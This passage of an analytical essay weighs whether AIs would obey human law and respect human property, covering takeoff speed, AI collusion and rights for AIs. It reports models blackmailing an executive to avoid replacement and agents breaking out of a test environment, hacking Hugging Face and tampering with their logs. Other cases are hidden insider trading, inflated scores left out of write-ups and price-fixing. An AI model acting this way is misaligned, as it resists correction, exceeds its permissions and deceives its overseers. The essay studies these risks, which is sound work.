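Assadi's argument, like Hanson's and Barnett's, fails if one AI or one united group of AIs can do without everyone else, which alignment pessimists think is likely. The table compares what each author relies on, and includes two sets of critics.

| Author | Why AIs would obey the law | Must human labor keep its value? | Takeoff assumed | Strongest objection |
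|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | They need the same law to keep the peace among themselves | No | Gradual and widely shared | AIs could keep a law of their own and leave humans out |
| Salib and Goldstein | They gain from trading with humans | Yes, once humans have sold their other assets | Slow enough for rights to come before AIs can easily win a war | Trade may become worth less than what AIs could seize |
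| Barnett | Honest work gets them more than crime | No | Gradual and widely shared | Stronger AIs have a better chance of getting away with crime |
| Assadi | Robbing humans would endanger their own property | No | Gradual | AIs could rob only owners who produce nothing |
| Alexander | Developers train them to | No | Possibly fast | The training may fail, or the law may change |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | They would ignore human claims once they safely could | No | Probably fast, though they expect the same result if it is slow | AIs may not find it easy to agree on robbing only humans |
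| Kulveit and colleagues | They may obey it while it stops serving humans | Yes, because people lose influence without it | Gradual | People may notice and resist |

Salib and Goldstein are the only defenders whose argument depends on AIs continuing to buy what humans sell. But every defender's argument except Alexander's depends on progress being slow enough that no AI gets far ahead of the others.

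### How fast will AI improve, and who will share in it?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine that AIs take over all AI research while the supply of computer chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who then improve the software again. Yudkowsky described a similar loop with an equation in 2008, but he didn't account for researchers finding the easy ideas first. Eth and Davidson weigh the two effects with a parameter called *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

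To see why, let *R* be all the research effort so far and *S* the efficiency of the software. In suitable units,

*S* = *R*ʳ

To double *S*, researchers have to multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*). But after each doubling the AIs get twice as much research done per month, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
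| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 4.3 months | 10 days | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient, so a fairly small difference in *r* determines whether everyone else has twelve years to adapt or less than two.

Eth and Davidson estimated *r* by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a program of a given quality fell to one-eighteenth between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that *r* is probably above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite later central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed that high and nothing else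 interfered, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. But the data are poor, and the ranges in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* fall on both sides of 1.

Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has recently been above 1 in AI. The best data, from the chess program Stockfish, give the lowest estimate. In other fields with good records, such as soybean yields, *r* is usually below 1, though estimates for semiconductors run from 2.5 to 5. He then cuts the chance of an explosion to between 5 and 10 percent, because past progress also relied on more chips and more data. During an explosion, the AIs would have to use the chips they had and produce their own data. In his example, an AI shut in a room could learn more about chess but not about geography.

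His point about chips has support. More AI researchers may not help much if they all have to wait for computers to run their experiments. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on how well research labor can replace computing power. If labor is a poor substitute, an explosion happens only under conditions in which human researchers alone could have caused one.

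Work that only people can do could be another bottleneck. If AIs instantly finish nine weeks' worth of a ten-week project, the project still takes a week. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), software must become more efficient and the human share of the work must also shrink fast enough. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, since nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

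Evidence from the laboratories was also mixed in the fall of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how much coding agents speed up the company's own work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

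*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) set a harder test by giving two models 3,000 hours each on specialized chips to invent a training method. It compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The better model achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Newer models that had apparently memorized the paper also fell short, so the models had trouble carrying out good ideas as well as coming up with them. In September, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

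In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published contrary evidence. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. Depending on the method, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and it falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

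The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts earlier mainly because of this assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AIs will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

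A company that doubles its pace hasn't shown that *r* is above 1. It may have gained a large workforce once, and each further gain may be smaller than the last. Still, Assadi's estimate of 5 to 10 percent now looks too low, because he published it before METR's assessment, which found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

A faster takeoff makes any lead matter more. At ten times today's pace, a company three months ahead would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at the present rate. Even a very fast takeoff wouldn't necessarily put one AI in charge, though, since rivals might keep up. Chan and colleagues warn that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else, but they think those checks could survive if new abilities spread to others.

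Abilities can spread through theft. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the trained model itself. That would reduce the developer's lead, but it would do less for the law-abiding economy, because two copies of one model might have the same goals and little reason to check each other.

### Could AIs agree to leave humans out?

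Even if several AIs stay closely matched, they might agree to rob only humans. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to be very good at making such agreements. Assadi doubts that rationality is enough, and a numerical example best illustrates his point about private information.

Suppose two AIs could fight over property worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects to gain 60 from a war and won't accept less. Their demands add up to 120, so they can't make a deal. If both knew they were evenly matched, each would expect only 40 from fighting, and both would accept an equal split. But an AI that proves its strength to a rival may also reveal its weaknesses.

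An AI could let others inspect its weights. Assadi doubts that anyone could interpret them well, and he isn't sure that sharing them would give AIs an advantage over humans, since people can scan one another's brains too. He seems too cautious here. As Filan told him on AXRP, people can already look at all of an AI's neurons and could keep a record of its training data, and they understand today's AIs better than they understand human brains. Inspection is more likely to show that two AIs are nearly identical than that either will keep a promise, but knowing they are nearly identical could still help them act together.

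Experiments in simulated markets show that AIs can cooperate at other people's expense. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had AI agents set prices for competing firms. The agents kept prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to make money in a simulated vending-machine business, had recruited rival agents to fix prices.

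Customers in markets with price-fixing resemble humans in the pessimists' forecast, since both are harmed by an agreement they have no part in. But price-fixing is easy to sustain, because each seller sees the others' prices every day and can cut its own if someone cheats. AIs that divided up human property would have to trust each other afterward, when the winners might be able to rob the rest once and for all.

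In a more worrying, real incident, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 of its internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

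These agents came from one company and had similar assignments, so they probably had little to bargain over. The incident therefore doesn't show that AIs with different owners and goals could agree to exclude humans, but it suggests there may be far fewer independent parties than AIs. If a thousand AIs all want different things, there are 499,500 pairs that could disagree. If they are copies of three models and each model's copies act together, there are only three pairs. Assadi's argument about bargaining would still apply to those three groups, but an agreement would be much easier for them to reach and monitor.

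### Would owners stay safe once they were useless and defenseless?

In the AXRP interview, Assadi said property does two things for a society. It settles who may use what, so nobody has to go door to door each night looking for an empty house, and it gives people a reason to work. Filan answered that neither purpose gives AIs much reason to let humans own things if humans no longer do anything useful.

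Assadi replied that working AIs will become useless too. He also suggested that they might want to retire, as some company founders work very hard for ten years so that they can sail around the world afterward. But a company that builds an AI to work would prefer one that never wanted to stop. Assadi agreed, and didn't want to rest his case on the possibility that AIs would want to retire.

Filan was also less sure than the pessimists that humans would be defenseless, since insurgents often do great damage to much stronger armies. He added that the more valuable things AIs own, the more humans could destroy, although AIs might also be much better at guarding them. This matters for Mohseni's model, where humans become less safe because the damage they can do doesn't keep up with AI wealth. If the damage grew along with that wealth, the threat wouldn't weaken.

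There is historical evidence for both sides. Assadi cites Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler and turned against the regime when it went after Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. Assadi concludes that attacks on one group's rights tend to spread. But when the Nazi state took the homes and businesses of Jews, many other Germans bought the stolen property cheaply, and most felt secure in their own property for years because it was clear who the victims were.

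The same state also murdered disabled people, whom its propaganda called useless. In August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, preached that if the state could kill unproductive people, everyone would be in danger once they grew old and weak. This is very close to Assadi's argument. Hitler halted the central killing program a few weeks later, after about 70,000 deaths, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients less openly until the end of the war. Fear of being next had some effect even under a murderous government, but it worked on people who knew they would grow old, and it didn't save most of the later victims.

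No one has yet seen how idle owners fare in an AI economy, because human labor is still valuable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Does obedience come from incentives or from training?

Hanson, Barnett and Assadi want AIs to obey the law because the AIs would lose too much by breaking it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers instead build AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their users order them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that loyally commit crimes for whoever controls them. Governments now depend on officials and soldiers who can refuse an illegal order, and would lose that protection if they replaced them with perfectly obedient machines.

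O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. Salib and Goldstein argue that duties won't work without rights, which is true of an AI that obeys only from fear. An AI trained to care about the law wouldn't need fear to obey it, but human safety would then depend on the training, and Hanson hoped to avoid that dependence.

Tests show that training is unreliable when an AI is under pressure. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave models free access to an imaginary company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to replace the AI and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to save itself, so the figure is weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. But the result fits Salib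 and Goldstein's prediction that AIs facing deletion will resist.

In an older experiment, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 manage a stock portfolio while its manager demanded better results. GPT-4 was given an inside tip. It traded on the tip in about three quarters of runs and usually hid the reason afterward. It did so less often when the researchers made detection seem more likely. This modestly supports Hanson, since even a model with no money of its own responded to the risk of being caught.

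The models that Owen and Bye tested also broke the rules when they were making little progress. The models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, even though they had written in their own notes that this would inflate the results. One of the write-ups didn't mention the repeated runs.

Other failures don't look like calculated crimes. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes a news report that Anthropic's model Claude had given the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Claude had also submitted incomplete visa applications through a real government website. If the model didn't understand that its actions had real effects, a fine wouldn't have deterred it, and a sincere wish to obey the law might not have helped either.

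In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. Hanson could point out that a company under commercial pressure held back a badly behaved product, as he expects companies to do. Pessimists could answer that a leading laboratory had failed to train a model to follow instructions reliably, and that its tests might not catch a model that hid its faults better.

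The two approaches can support each other. Suppose an AI gains 1 by robbing a human and loses 50 if someone reports it, and each theft has one witness, chosen at random from all AIs. Theft leaves the AI worse off on average once more than 2 percent of AIs report what they see. Developers who trained even a small minority to uphold the law could therefore deter many selfish AIs. This also partly answers Byrnes, who asked who would staff the courts and police in a society of purely selfish AIs. But this deterrence works only if the AIs that enforce the law are stronger than the thieves, so it can't restrain an AI that has become far stronger than all the others.

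### Would giving AIs rights lower the risk or raise it?

None of the main defenders wants to give rights to today's chatbots, but they disagree with their critics about whether to prepare for AIs that would qualify for rights or avoid building them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that AIs would probably kill everyone if they took over AI research as soon as 2027, and points out that governments could stop the laboratories or the laboratories could choose to stop.

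The blackmail test supports one premise of the case for rights, that an AI may resist being replaced, but nobody has tested the proposed solution. An experiment would need an AI with lasting goals, savings it trusted people to let it keep, and a real opportunity to commit a profitable crime.

Assadi did suggest a way to test a related claim. He thought it would be easy to train an early-2026 model to hand its wages to its maker. On AXRP, he asked whether Filan expected this to become very difficult once AIs could do tasks that take a person ten hours. Filan thought it would get harder, but guessed that the serious difficulty would come with tasks that take about six months. He declined to make a firm prediction because a deceptive AI might still be biding its time. According to Chan and colleagues, the best AIs now do research tasks that take experts hours to days, so developers could soon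 try the experiment. But even if an AI handed over its wages, it might be complying only temporarily, as Filan pointed out.

Rights might also slow AI development more than Assadi would like, though someone who wants a pause would see that as an advantage. He compared the cost of training an AI to a signing bonus for a new employee. But he believed training a model costs about as much as running it over its lifetime, so the bonus would be half of what the company spent on the AI, and he had never heard of a human worker getting such a deal.

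This disagreement depends more on how fast AI develops than on any evidence about AI behavior. In the future that Filan and Assadi discussed, AIs spend a few decades working with people, earning money and coming to depend on human law before human labor loses its value. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AIs may be able to automate all office work within about a year. A legislature would hardly have time to pass a law, and no AI would have time to build up savings worth protecting. The rights would then do little to deter an attack, but AIs could still use those rights to buy computing power.

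Lawmakers could pass a cautious law that lets them withdraw AIs' rights if AIs become dangerous. But AIs would know this, and those that expected to lose their property soon would have less reason to behave well.

### How the answers depend on one another

Suppose law protects humans only if three conditions hold: no AI gets out of reach of the others, AIs can't agree to exclude humans, and idle owners keep their protection. If the first has a 90 percent chance of holding, and the other two each have an independent 60 percent chance when it does, the chance that all three hold is about 32 percent. Proof that the last two were certain would raise it to 90 percent.

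If the first chance is only 10 percent, the chance that all three go well is less than 4 percent, and certainty about the last two would raise it only to 10 percent. So if pessimists are right to expect a fast takeoff controlled by one project, arguments about bargaining and retired AIs hardly matter.

A slow takeoff doesn't settle the disagreement, because AIs that coordinate perfectly can act as one even if no single AI is far ahead of the others. Evidence that copies of a model band together therefore counts against the idea of a law-abiding AI economy, however fast takeoff is.

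Training becomes more important as the other protections fail. An AI with no rivals has nobody to fear and does not need courts to protect its property. If it lets humans keep what they own, that is either because its developers succeeded in making it want to or by luck.
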